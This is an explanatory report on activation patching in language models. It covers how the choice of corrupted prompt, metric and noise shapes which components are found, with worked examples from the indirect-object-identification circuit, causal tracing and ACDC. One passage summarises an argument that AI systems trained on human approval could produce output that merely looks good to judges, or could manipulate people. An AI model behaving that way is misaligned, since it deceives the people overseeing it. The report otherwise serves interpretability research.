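# Counterfactual prompts in activation patching: how much must be known about the concept before the experiment starts

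## What activation patching compares, and why it needs a second input

Activation patching is a technique for finding which internal parts of a neural network produce a given behaviour. A researcher runs the network on two inputs, copies some internal values from one run into the other, and measures how the output changes. Researchers use it mostly on language models, as part of mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out what algorithms trained networks use. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) lists interchange intervention, causal tracing, resample ablation and causal mediation analysis as other names for the technique, though some of these also have narrower meanings.

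What an activation patching experiment can find depends on how the two inputs differ, and the experimenter has to choose that difference. This report is about how much the experimenter must already know about the concept the network is using.

### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer takes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and scores every token in its vocabulary as a candidate for the next token. These scores are called logits, and a fixed formula turns them into probabilities. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, write the model as a function from a sequence of tokens to V logits, where V is the size of the vocabulary.

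A stack of layers sits between the tokens and the logits. Each token enters as a vector, a list of numbers, and each layer adds to that vector. The running total is called the residual stream. A layer typically contains attention heads and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron). Attention heads carry information between positions in the text, so a head at the last word can use a name from the start of the sentence. The MLP processes each position separately and is made of many simple units called neurons. Every component takes its input from the residual stream and adds its output back, so an early head can pass information directly to a much later one. The numbers a component produces on a particular prompt are its activations. GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model used in much of the early work, has 12 layers with 12 heads each, for a total of 144 heads.

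Researchers often draw this as a graph, with components as nodes and the flow of information between them as edges. A circuit is a small part of the graph that carries out some behaviour. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) define it operationally as a sparse set of components and connections that recovers a substantial fraction of the full model's performance on a task. They add that the result depends on how researchers draw the graph, select the edges and measure performance.

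A circuit found in this way is a list of parts, and researchers describe what each part does afterwards. In the best-known circuit, which completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", some heads are called "name movers" because they copy a name from earlier in the sentence to the output. The label is a hypothesis about what the head does, and it can be wrong even if the head matters. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) complain in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that researchers have commonly treated such hypotheses as conclusions.

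### Why one input is not enough

Suppose a researcher wants to know how a model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". They could delete a component's output and check whether the model still answers "Rome". But as Heimersheim and Nanda explain, the activations on this prompt hold many pieces of information at once, such as that the sentence is in English, that it states a fact about a location, and that the landmark is the Colosseum. Deleting a component may spoil the answer by removing any of these.

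A second prompt narrows this down. If it reads "The Louvre is in", only the landmark changes, while the language and the kind of statement stay fixed, so copying activations between the two runs picks out components that deal with the landmark. If it reads "Il Colosseo è dentro", the landmark stays fixed and the language changes, so the same procedure picks out components that track language. Comparing "The Colosseum is in the city of" with "The Colosseum is in the country of" finds the components that determine which attribute the model recalls. All three experiments could use the same model and first prompt and still find different components, because each varies a different property.

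Activation patching does not detect components that respond only to what the two prompts share. If one prompt is about Angela Merkel and the other about Joe Biden, and both ask which country the person leads, patching between them will find components that respond to the change of person. It will miss components that register "political leader" or "the answer is a country", since these do the same thing in both runs. This is useful when the researcher wants to ignore such components, but it can mislead a researcher who has forgotten about them.

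The usual advice, given in the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), is therefore to write a second prompt that removes the relevant information and keeps the rest as similar as possible. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) applies this rule more strictly, patching only between examples that differ in just the one variable to be located. To follow either rule, the researcher must already know which information is relevant.

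### One patching run, in both directions

Take "The Colosseum is in" as the clean prompt, on which the model shows the behaviour, and "The Louvre is in" as the corrupted prompt. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe an experiment of three runs:

1. Run the model on the clean prompt and save the activations of every component of interest. The model answers "Rome".
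2. Run the model on the corrupted prompt and record the output. The model answers "Paris".
3. Run the model on the corrupted prompt again, but when the computation reaches one chosen component, overwrite its activation with the one saved from the clean run. Let everything after it proceed normally, and see how far the output has moved from "Paris" towards "Rome".

The researcher then repeats the third run for each remaining component in the model. Patching clean activations into the corrupted run is called denoising, and it tests whether a component's clean activation is enough to restore the behaviour. The reverse, called noising, patches corrupted activations into the clean run and tests whether the behaviour depends on the clean activation.

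The two directions can give different results. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with a component C that takes input from A and B. If C works only when both inputs are right, corrupting A alone (noising) breaks the behaviour, but restoring A alone (denoising) does not bring it back, because B is still corrupted. The same is true of B, so only noising finds the two components. If either input is enough for C, the results reverse. Corrupting A alone does no harm because B is still intact, and restoring A alone brings the behaviour back.

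They also work through an invented circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination by raising the logit for "Prize". With random English words as the corrupted prompt, noising shows that the head, the neuron and both words are all necessary. Denoising identifies only the neuron. Its clean activation was computed from clean versions of everything before it, so restoring it makes the earlier parts look unimportant.

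Real models also contain components where either one is enough to do the job. When researchers knock out a name mover head, backup heads that had been inactive start doing the same job. Heimersheim and Nanda cite an estimate that these backups compensate for about 0.7 of the lost effect, so knocking out the original head still has a measurable effect, but one that understates the head's importance.

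### Putting a number on the effect

"Moved towards Rome" needs a measure. A common one is the logit difference, the logit for the correct answer minus the logit for a chosen wrong one, here "Rome" minus "Paris". Since prompts differ in how strongly the model favours its answer, Zhang and Nanda divide the change by the largest change one would expect:

$$\text{normalised effect} = \frac{\text{patched} - \text{corrupted}}{\text{clean} - \text{corrupted}}$$

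A value of 0 means the patch had no effect, and a value of 1 means it fully restored the clean behaviour. Suppose the logit difference is 3.5 on the clean prompt and −3.5 on the corrupted one, and patching one head raises the corrupted run's logit difference to 1.4. The numerator is 1.4 + 3.5 = 4.9, the denominator is 3.5 + 3.5 = 7, and the effect is 4.9 / 7 = 0.7.

A patch that only removed the model's preference between "Rome" and "Paris" would give a logit difference of 0, and so a normalised effect of 3.5/7 = 0.5, although it carried no information about Rome. With a symmetrical pair like this one, scores up to about a half can come from weakening the wrong answer. The second prompt determines the wrong answer, so the choice of corruption affects the measurement as well as the intervention.

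Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, apply the same formula to the logit of the clean answer alone. Effects in less tidy settings can be much smaller than 0.7. In *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026), patching two groups of tokens between prompt conditions recovered 16.2% of the change in output for Gemma-4-E4B-it and 19.3% for a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, both recent open models. That paper measured the change with KL divergence, which compares whole probability distributions over the next token instead of two chosen answers.

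### Where the method comes from

Activation patching descends from causal mediation analysis, a set of methods for splitting a cause's effect into the routes it takes. In 2001, the computer scientist Judea Pearl gave the example of a drug that acts on a disease but also causes headaches. Patients take aspirin for the headaches, and the aspirin affects the disease too. The drug has an indirect effect through the aspirin, which is called a mediator, and a direct effect by every other route.

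*Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) studied gender bias, with neurons and attention heads in the role of the aspirin. The survey *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) credits that work with popularising causal methods in the study of language models. In the 2020 paper's worked example, the model assigned a probability of about 3.1% to "he" and 22.4% to "she" after "The nurse said that", a ratio of roughly 0.14. Replacing "nurse" with "man" changed the probabilities to 31.5% and 2.4%, a ratio of about 13.1. The total effect of the edit is the proportional change in the ratio, 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 92.6.

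To find the share that flows through one component, call it z, they left "nurse" in place and set z to the value it takes when the sentence has "man". Writing y for the ratio of "he" to "she", the indirect effect is

$$\text{indirect effect} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{y(\text{nurse sentence, } z \text{ from man sentence})}{y(\text{nurse sentence})} - 1\right]$$

averaged over many sentences. This is a noising patch: the nurse sentence shows the biased behaviour, and one activation comes from the altered sentence. The direct effect reverses the arrangement, changing the word while holding z at its old value. Language models suit this analysis better than patients do. Nobody can observe the same patient both with and without the drug, but a researcher can run the same model on both sentences.

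Vig and colleagues found that, on a set of sentences that test whom a pronoun refers to, changing 10 of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads matched the effect of changing all of them at once. But they had already chosen to study gender when they designed the prompts. They built 2,873 sentences from 17 templates and 169 professions. Each profession had crowdsourced ratings of how stereotypically and how definitionally male or female it was. Their edit, named "set-gender", replaced stereotypically female professions with "man" and stereotypically male ones with "woman". The choice to vary gender came from earlier work on bias and from the people who rated the professions, not from the patching procedure.

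A variant in the same study shows how much the result depended on the edit. When the replacement word was "person" and the measured continuation was "they", the neurons that carried the effect in the medium-sized GPT-2 were spread much more evenly across the layers. Vig and colleagues read this as a sign that the model had not learned a distinct representation of gender-neutral reference. With the same sentences and model but a different second input, the experiment located the effect differently.

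### What the automated workflow automates

Sweeping through a model by hand is slow, and most later work on the method has tried to speed it up. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) describes a workflow common to earlier searches for circuits. The researcher first picks a behaviour, writes a dataset of prompts that show it, and chooses a metric. They then decide whether to study whole layers, heads or single neurons, perhaps separately at each position in the text. Finally, they patch repeatedly to remove the parts of the model that the behaviour does not need.

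Their example is the greater-than task, in which GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with two digits above 17. The metric is the probability of the valid endings minus that of the invalid ones. The corrupted dataset contains similar sentences whose starting year ends in 01, which rules out almost no endings.

Their algorithm, ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), takes over the patching. It starts with the full graph of the model and works backwards from the output. At each component it takes the incoming edges one at a time and replaces what flows along the edge with the activation from the corrupted prompt. It then measures how far the output distribution has drifted from that of the intact model, using KL divergence. If G is the full model, H the graph so far and H′ the graph without the edge, the algorithm deletes the edge for good when

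$$D_{KL}(G \,\|\, H') - D_{KL}(G \,\|\, H) < \tau$$

where τ is a threshold that the user sets. Whatever survives is the circuit. On the greater-than task ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges, and earlier researchers had found every one of the 68 by hand.

This saves work, but only the patching is automatic. The researcher must still choose the behaviour, the clean prompts, the corrupted prompts, the metric and the level of detail at the start, and the result is sensitive to these choices. On two tiny transformers built to run known programs, ACDC performed poorly when it patched in activations from corrupted prompts, but recovered the circuit perfectly when it overwrote activations with zeros. Conmy and colleagues suggested automatically varying the corrupted dataset as future work.

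Faster methods also start from a pair of prompts. Exhaustive patching needs a separate run of the model for every component, and Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion neuron-and-position combinations for a single 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. Attribution patching uses gradients to estimate all those effects from two forward passes and one backward pass. But Kramár and colleagues still formally define a model's behaviour using a given distribution over pairs of clean and reference prompts, plus a metric.

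### Three things a researcher might have to know

"Knowing the concept beforehand" can mean several things, and an experiment may demand one of them without the others.

Anyone who writes a prompt pair by hand needs to know which property to vary. Wong and colleagues remark that the corrupted prompt "essentially defines the task". Their study of multiple-choice questions uses two corrupted prompts, one that swaps the letter attached to the correct option and one that swaps the option's content. They could write both because they already suspected that the model handles choosing an answer separately from choosing its letter.

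A researcher can often start without knowing which algorithm the model uses. Sharkey and colleagues discuss a small transformer trained on modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces. People might expect it to carry digits, but it had learned a method based on Fourier transforms, which researchers understood only in retrospect. The property to vary is still obvious in such a case, since a researcher can simply change the numbers. Finding a circuit does not necessarily reveal the algorithm. Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits for one copying task from five models, using input words of different frequency. The circuits looked different, but in every model except the smallest, a core shared across most frequency bands recovered at least 99% of circuit performance. They found no reliable evidence that the differences in structure meant differences in computation.

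The last is which label fits a component once the experiment has identified it. ACDC and similar methods return an unlabelled graph. People then guess what each part does, based on the examples they look at, and design further tests. Sharkey and colleagues cite a study of BERT, an earlier Google language model, in which human annotators gave the same directions in the model's activations very different meanings depending on which dataset the examples came from. So even if a method found a circuit without any human choices, describing that circuit could still require a good deal of human judgement.

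The varied property is the hardest of the three to postpone, because patching requires two inputs that differ in some way. The researcher doesn't have to name that difference, though. A second prompt drawn at random also differs from the first, and much of the dispute over automatic substitutes is about whether such a difference is good enough.

How much must be known about a concept in advance matters most where human concepts may be a poor guide. Sharkey and colleagues argue that models that predict protein structure, a task people cannot do unaided, may represent things nobody has yet described. No one can deliberately write a contrast pair for such a concept. For a different reason, Kumar and Garrabrant's post *Thoughts on Human Models* urges more safety research on AI systems that do not model people. They argue that a system that has learned what people approve of may produce output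 that looks good to a human judge without being good, which makes the judge's check less independent, and that a system would need accurate models of people to manipulate them. They concede that information about people is hard to keep out altogether, because even an abstract puzzle reveals something about whoever set it. They are writing about the design of advanced AI in general and do not discuss patching, but the worry extends to automated analysis, since a tool that invents its own prompt pairs by imitating the distinctions people draw would have to contain some model of those people.

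## How the prompt pairs for indirect object identification were built

The name mover heads come from a study of GPT-2 small that later work on patching often returns to. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) tried to explain from start to finish how the model completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They call this task indirect object identification (IOI). Mary is the indirect object (IO), the person who receives the drink. John is the subject (S), and the two occurrences of his name are S1 and S2. The model predicts the name at the last word of the prompt, which they call END.

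The prompts came from 15 templates, such as "Then, [B] and [A] went to the [PLACE]. [B] gave a [OBJECT] to". The slots were filled at random, with names from a list of 100 English first names and with places and objects from a hand-made list of 20 common words. Each template also had a version with the first two names swapped, so the right answer was sometimes the first name and sometimes the second. Every inserted word is a single GPT-2 token, so each slot stays at the same position in all prompts from the same template. Over 100,000 of these prompts, the model gave the indirect object a higher logit than the subject 99.3% of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56.

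### The ABC reference set

A second set of prompts, called ABC, uses the same templates for comparison but with three unrelated names, as in "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Carol gave a drink to". The sentence is still grammatical, but it no longer has one obvious recipient.

They used ABC to trace connections between heads with a form of activation patching that they named path patching. Ordinary patching changes everything downstream of a component. Path patching changes only what one head sends directly to one destination, such as the final logits or a later head:

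1. Run the model on an IOI prompt and on the matching ABC prompt, and save the activations of every head.
2. Run the IOI prompt again with one head set to its ABC activation and all the other heads frozen at their IOI activations. Record what the destination would now compute.
3. Run the IOI prompt a last time, changing only the destination to the recorded value, and measure how far the logit difference moves.

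They also used ABC to switch heads off. Setting a head's output to zero gave noisy results, perhaps because later components rely on its average output as a baseline. So they used mean ablation, which replaces an activation with its average over a reference distribution, a chosen set of prompts. The obvious choice would have been the IOI prompts themselves. To see why that fails, split a head's activation on prompt x into two parts:

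$$a(x) = c + v(x)$$

Here c is the part of the head's output that is the same on every prompt in the reference distribution, and v(x) is the part that changes from prompt to prompt. Averaging mixes together the v(x) for many different names but leaves c unchanged. Every IOI prompt repeats a name, so when the average is taken over IOI prompts, the information that some name occurs twice is part of c and remains after the ablation. No name occurs twice in an ABC prompt, so an average over ABC prompts does not contain that information.

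In their companion post, *some lessons learned from studying indirect object*, Wang and colleagues report that they at first mistakenly averaged over IOI prompts from a single template. Ablating the heads that detect the repeated name then had almost no effect. The average still contained the information that a name was repeated, though not which one, and this was enough for the rest of the circuit to keep working.

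They kept the other half of the first design, averaging only over prompts from the same template. The sixth token might be a verb in one template and a name in another, so averaging across templates would mix grammatical roles. Within one template, each position always has the same role, so the ablated head keeps its grammatical information but loses its information about the names.

### What they had to know first

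Quite a lot of knowledge went into these choices:

- GPT-2 small can do the task, and the answer is a single token.
- The names carry the relevant information. The place and the object do not.
- Two facts about the names matter separately: which name is the repeated one, and that there is a repeated name at all.
- Grammar can stay constant. This is a stronger assumption than it looks, because "indirect object" is itself a grammatical role. A component that works out that a recipient should come next would behave the same way on IOI and ABC prompts, so comparing the two sets would not find it.

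The researchers learned the importance of repetition partly along the way, from the failed ablation. They had already proposed a circuit containing heads that detect duplicates, so they could see that the null result made no sense. A researcher without that hypothesis might have concluded that the heads did not matter.

The choice of task also relied on prior knowledge. Wang and colleagues picked IOI partly because it "admits an interpretable algorithm": find all the names, remove any that occur twice, and output the one that remains. Redwood Research, the AI safety organisation where they worked, publicly asked for more examples of behaviours with a simple heuristic, ideally one that a Python function could carry out. It gave the heuristic for IOI as "fill in the name that appeared only once so far". The companion post calls this approach "streetlight interpretability", because it selects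 behaviours that researchers can already see clearly, and warns that IOI is probably unrepresentative of how hard interpretability is in general.

The same qualities keep the task in use. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) chose it because the answer is one token, the template varies in controlled ways, and there is a published circuit to compare against. But that circuit is now so well known that language models can recite it. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces an answer in which a model correctly lists heads 9.6 and 9.9 (layer 9, heads 6 and 9) as name movers, but wrongly credits the work to Anthropic and includes a head, 7.6, that is not in the published circuit. Even with such errors, this recall means IOI is no longer a fair test of whether an automated researcher can find a circuit without already knowing it.

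### What they found without knowing it

The choices above did not specify any particular head or how many there would be. Wang and colleagues started at the output and worked backwards, looking at each step for the earlier heads that fed into the ones they had just found. They ended with 26 heads of seven types.

| Head type | Number | What the heads do |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate token | 3 | At S2, attend back to S1 and signal that the name has occurred before |
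| Previous token | 2 | Copy information about the subject's name onto the word after S1 |
| Induction | 4 | At S2, attend to the word after S1 and send a similar signal by this longer route |
| S-inhibition | 4 | At END, attend to S2 and turn the name movers away from the repeated name |
| Name mover | 3 | At END, attend to the indirect object and copy it to the output |
| Negative name mover | 2 | Attend to names and lower their logits |
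| Backup name mover | 8 | Take over the copying when the name movers are gone |

Wang and colleagues found the name movers first, because changing what these heads send directly to the output causes the largest drop in the logit difference. The heads put an average of 59% of their attention on the indirect object. To check that they copy names in general, Wang and colleagues calculated what each head's output would be if it attended only to a given name. That name was among the top five resulting tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

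The three-step algorithm includes removing the repeated name but does not specify how. In the model, four S-inhibition heads change where the name movers attend, without deleting the name. When Wang and colleagues patched all four with activations from ABC prompts, the name movers shifted some of their attention from the indirect object back to the subject.

Path patching also found two heads, 10.7 and 11.10, that push against the right answer, which nothing in the algorithm suggests. Wang and colleagues speculated that these heads help the model hedge, so that its loss is lower when it is wrong. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) later gave a more general account of head 10.7. When earlier layers predict a word that has already appeared in the text, the head lowers that word's score, which improves the model's predictions on ordinary text. The label "negative name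 mover" describes this behavior on prompts where the predicted word is always a name.

Wang and colleagues found the backup heads only because they checked whether they had missed any name movers. When they knocked out all three known name movers at once, the logit difference fell by just 5%. They then ran path patching again and kept the eight heads with the largest effects that did not already belong to another type, using a 2% cut-off that they describe as arbitrary. Of the eight, four behave much like name movers, two copy both names about equally, one favours the subject, and one seems to track the subjects of clauses. The researchers guessed that the model had learned to cope with damage because it was trained with dropout, which disables random parts of the network.

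More recent work suggests that some of these heads respond gradually rather than switching on. A knockout cannot show the difference, because it has only two settings, on and off. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) used pairs of IOI sentences with the two names exchanged, and moved name movers 9.6 and 9.9 in steps from their activations on one sentence towards their activations on the other. Of the ten later heads that this could affect, seven responded roughly linearly. All seven already opposed the name movers in the intact model, and their opposition shrank as the name movers' signal did. A head that seems to act as a backup would then just be opposing the name movers less. The effect is by far the strongest in head 10.7, and two heads on the paper's list of backups hardly responded, so this may not explain every backup head.

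Wang and colleagues also missed parts of the circuit. The model kept 87% of its logit difference when they ablated all attention heads outside the circuit, though this figure depends on the kind of ablation. But when they searched for counterexamples, they found groups of heads whose removal hurt the circuit far more than it hurt the full model, or the reverse, with gaps of up to 87% of the original logit difference. They also suspect that the model uses slightly different circuits for different templates, which their averages would hide.

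### Does the pair decide the algorithm?

These discoveries support the view that a prompt pair determines which property varies but not which algorithm the model uses. The pairs do not even assume that the model has attention heads. *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024) applies the same kind of contrast to Mamba, a type of language model without them.

A model could also do IOI in more than one way. It could look for the name that occurs once, or it could work out from the grammar that John is the giver and that people rarely give things to themselves. Changing to three unrelated names disrupts both methods, so a drop in performance on ABC does not show which one the model uses. To separate them, Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence that repeats the indirect object, such as "Mary had a good day", between the opening about John and Mary and the part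 where John gives the milk. A model that relied on grammar should not be affected, since John is still the giver. GPT-2 small preferred the subject's name on 23.4% of these prompts, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence repeated the subject instead, the figure was 0.4%. So the model does rely on counting repetitions, though it still got most of the altered prompts right, and Wang and colleagues say they do not fully understand how it handles them.

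The view needs one qualification. A prompt pair does not choose the algorithm, but it does limit which steps of the algorithm an experiment can detect. The clearest case is the signal that the S-inhibition heads send. Wang and colleagues suspected that it had two parts, a token signal (avoid the name "John") and a position signal (avoid the place where John's name first occurred). They built six datasets that kept one part while scrambling or reversing the other, then patched the S-inhibition heads from each. With the position signal intact and a random name in the token signal, the logit difference fell from 3.55 to 2.45. With the right name but the position reversed, it fell to −0.99, so the model now favoured the wrong person. All six results roughly fit

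$$\text{logit difference} \approx 2.31\,S_{\text{pos}} + 0.99\,S_{\text{tok}}$$

where each S is 1 for an intact signal and −1 for a reversed one, and S_tok is 0 for a random name. Position matters more than twice as much as the name.

Wang and colleagues expected "position" to mean mostly the distance between the two occurrences of the subject's name, but they left the question open. It was not a count from the start of the sentence, because adding words there made no difference.

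In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) found instead that three features mattered for the repeated name, and that these responded to whether the name had earlier come before or after the word "and". Features are the recurring patterns that a sparse autoencoder, a small network, learns to add together, a few at a time, to reconstruct a model's activations. All 15 templates join the two names with "and", and the original experiments had never varied that word. Reversing the order of the names changed both their positions and their side of "and", so it could not separate the two effects.

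Kissane and colleagues then wrote two corruptions to separate the possibilities, and patched the output at S2 of the attention layers that contain the induction heads. The first replaced all the names and added filler at the start and between the two occurrences of the subject, but kept the repeated name on the same side of "and". The model retained 93% of its logit difference, measured against removing those outputs altogether. The second changed only "and" to "alongside", and the model retained 43%. The hypothesis came from features that the autoencoder had learned without any contrast pair, but testing it still required pairs written by people who knew which word to change.

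### Several corruptions of one sentence

Heimersheim and Nanda list the options for the sentence "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to", where the answer is "Mary". The table below shortens their examples.

| Corrupted prompt | Change | Property it traces |
|---|---|---|
| John and Alice … John, or Alice and Bob … Alice | New names, same structure | Where the model represents the names |
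| John and Mary … Mary | The names swap roles | The value and the position of the indirect object |
| Mary and John … Mary | The names swap places | The value of the indirect object, with its position fixed |
| John and Mary … Alice, or Alice and Mary … John | No name is repeated | What is specific to IOI, such as the repetition |
| Alice and Bob … Charlie | All names are new and different | All the relevant components |

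In the clean sentence the answer is Mary, whose name comes second. Swapping the roles makes the answer John, whose name comes first. Components that track the recipient's identity and components that track the position of the recipient's name will both respond to this change, so patching with this corruption cannot distinguish them. With "Mary and John … Mary" the answer is again John, but his name now comes second, as Mary's did in the clean sentence. A component that tracks only position should behave the same in both runs, so patching will not detect it.

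Changes like this are easy to mislabel. Heimersheim and Nanda say the swapped-places corruption does not alter which name is the subject, but in their example the subject changes from John to Mary. The prompt "Mary and John … John" would fit their description. Its answer is still Mary and only her position changes, so it traces position rather than value, the reverse of what their table lists. Wang and colleagues used this edit when they reversed the position signal and kept the token signal.

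Replacing only the second mention of the repeated name is a narrower change than replacing every name. "John and Mary … Alice" keeps both candidates in place and removes only the repetition that rules one of them out. The ABC design, "Alice and Bob … Charlie", changes the candidates' names and removes the repetition at the same time, so patching with it finds many kinds of components but doesn't show what any of them responds to. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend narrow changes for exploring and broad ones for confirming a proposed circuit.

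Zhang and Nanda tested how much the choice of replacement names matters by patching one head at a time. When they replaced S2 with the indirect object's name, which swaps the roles, they detected only one of the three name movers. When they replaced S1 and the indirect object with random names, almost every variant of the method they tried detected all three. They argue that the role swap traces the identity or position of the recipient, while new names at fixed positions show where the model processes the names themselves.

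### Choosing the metric

After choosing the prompts, the researcher must choose what to measure, which also requires knowledge of the task. The logit difference compares two answers. With a role-swapped pair, both come from the prompts, as in *Beyond Patching* (2026), because each name is right in one prompt and wrong in the other. An ABC prompt has no correct answer, so the researcher has to choose which name to compare with "Mary", knowing that the likely mistake is to repeat "John".

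The logit difference equals the log odds between the two names, as *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* points out. An average of 3.56 corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1 in favour of the right name, but the average probability of that name is only 49%. Most of the remaining probability goes to words other than the two names, and the logit difference does not measure this.

Here is an invented example. Suppose the model gives "Mary" 49%, "John" 1.4% and all other words together 49.6%. Somebody then ablates a head whose job is to signal that a name comes next, and both names lose half their probability: "Mary" has 24.5%, "John" 0.7%, and other words 74.8%. The odds are still 35 to 1, so the logit difference does not move. With P for the distribution before the ablation and Q for the one after it, the KL divergence does move:

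$$D_{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = 0.49\ln\frac{0.49}{0.245} + 0.014\ln\frac{0.014}{0.007} + 0.496\ln\frac{0.496}{0.748} \approx 0.15$$

By this measure the head does matter. Zhang and Nanda would leave it out because they regard a head that boosts all names as important to the model but not part of the IOI circuit. That is a reasonable decision about what IOI means, and using the logit difference builds it into the experiment before any patching begins.

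KL divergence needs no list of rival answers. Conmy and colleagues preferred it for automated searches partly because a circuit can have a larger logit difference than the whole model. For example, the IOI circuit without its two negative name movers has a logit difference of 4.07, against 3.56 for the full model, so a search that simply maximised the logit difference would remove those heads. KL divergence treats a departure from the full model in either direction as an error. However, Heimersheim and Nanda note that it also picks up variation that the researcher may not care about.

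Measuring the probability of the right answer can miss the negative heads altogether. In Zhang and Nanda's role-swap experiment, the corrupted prompt left the original answer with a probability of only 0.03, so no head could lower it by more than that, and head 11.10 fell short of their detection threshold. With ABC-style corruption, the probability was about 0.0005, and they detected neither negative head. Using the logit difference, which can fall below zero, they detected both heads in both experiments.

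Averaging can also hide failures. *gpt 2 sometimes fails at ioi* ran GPT-2 small on all nine million sentences that fit one ordering of the original templates and word lists. Some of the logit differences were negative, and the model failed at the task for the name Lisa. A circuit that explains the model's good average performance may explain nothing on the prompts where the model fails.

*What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026), a study of how added vectors change whether a model refuses requests, used both kinds of measure. The logit difference might have missed some of the effects, so the study also checked its results with a directional version of KL divergence, which measures how far the patched output diverges from each of the two unpatched runs and takes the difference. The two metrics gave similar results, and the study kept the logit difference. The directional version does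 not require naming answer tokens, but it still requires a corrupted prompt, because one of the unpatched runs uses that prompt.

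## Corrupting prompts by rule: noise, word swaps and pairs written by software

Building the IOI datasets required templates, lists of names and a good idea of which words mattered. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) did not need to write a second prompt. They wanted to know where GPT-2 XL, the 1.5-billion-parameter version of GPT-2, recalls facts such as the location of the Space Needle. Their method, causal tracing, produces the corrupted run by adding random noise to the clean prompt.

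### Causal tracing with noise

A transformer first looks up an embedding for each token, which is the vector that enters the first layer. Causal tracing interferes at this point:

1. Run the model on "The Space Needle is in downtown" and save every activation. The expected answer is "Seattle".
2. Run the same prompt again, but add random numbers to the embeddings of the tokens that name the subject, here the Space Needle. The numbers come from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with a standard deviation three times that of the model's token embeddings. The model loses much of its information about which building the sentence describes.
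3. Run the noisy version once more, but set the activation at one token and one layer back to its clean value. Let the rest of the computation proceed from there.

Each run gives a probability for "Seattle", and the method compares them:

$$\text{total effect} = P_{\text{clean}} - P_{\text{noisy}} \qquad \text{indirect effect} = P_{\text{restored}} - P_{\text{noisy}}$$

Meng and colleagues did this for 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL already predicted correctly, with ten samples of noise for each. The noise cut the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.47%. Restoring late layers at the last token of the prompt helped a lot, as expected, because the model makes its prediction there. More surprisingly, restoring middle layers at the last token of the subject also helped. Restoring layer 15 at that token raised the probability by 8.7 percentage points on average.

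To separate the effect of the MLPs from that of attention, they restored ten layers at a time, because restoring a single layer had almost no effect. At the subject's last token, restoring the MLPs gained up to 6.6 points and restoring attention only 1.6. They proposed that the middle MLP layers retrieve stored facts about a subject when the model reaches the end of the name. There are exceptions, such as "Windows Media Player", where the decisive token was "Windows".

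Adding noise to the subject required no second sentence, but someone had to mark which words were the subject. The facts came from the CounterFact dataset, which stores each one as a subject, a relation and an object, so the subjects were already marked. That format reflects a theory of what a fact consists of and which words carry it. The researcher no longer has to name the property being varied, but does have to say where in the prompt it is. For a task that nobody understands, this may be just as hard. Adding noise to every token would avoid the choice, but it would destroy all the information in the prompt at once, so a successful restoration would be little evidence of which part mattered.

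*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applied the same noise to models that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. In all four models, it found an early site at the last subject token, mostly in the MLPs, and a late site dominated by attention.

### Noise compared with a related word

Zhang and Nanda tested whether the middle-layer site depends on the noise. They built 145 pairs from Meng and colleagues' prompts, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and "Kinkakuji Temple is in the city of". The prompts in each pair have the same number of tokens but different answers. They corrupted the subject with noise in one version of the experiment and replaced it with the subject from the paired prompt in the other.

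When Zhang and Nanda restored five neighbouring MLP layers at a time, noise gave a clear peak around layer 16, but with swaps the peak was hardly noticeable. Across different numbers of restored layers, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with swaps. Restoring several layers together also exaggerated the peak. With noise, and with probability as the measure, it was 1.4 to 1.75 times as high as the sum of the effects of restoring the same layers one at a time.

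Word swaps sometimes produce a sharper peak than noise. In GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, swapping in other numbers concentrated the effect up to four times more sharply than noise for addition and subtraction, though the two methods nearly agreed for multiplication. On the greater-than task in GPT-2 small, swaps identified heads 6.9, 7.10, 8.11 and 9.1, all found in earlier studies. With the same metric, the logit difference, noise identified only two of these, along with several heads that did not fit the earlier results.

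Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise gives the model inputs unlike its training data, so that its usual mechanisms stop working. To look for signs of this in the IOI circuit, they added noise to the second mention of the subject's name. The name movers put 0.58 of their attention on the indirect object in clean prompts, but under noise they put 0.26 there and 0.21 on the subject's first mention. This is weak evidence, because attention would also split evenly if the noise had only hidden which name was repeated. Stronger evidence comes from restoring the S-inhibition heads, which steer the name movers away from the repeated name. This recovered the full logit difference after a swap (1.04 on the normalised scale) but only about half of it after noise (0.49), so under noise the rest of the circuit could not make full use of the restored signal.

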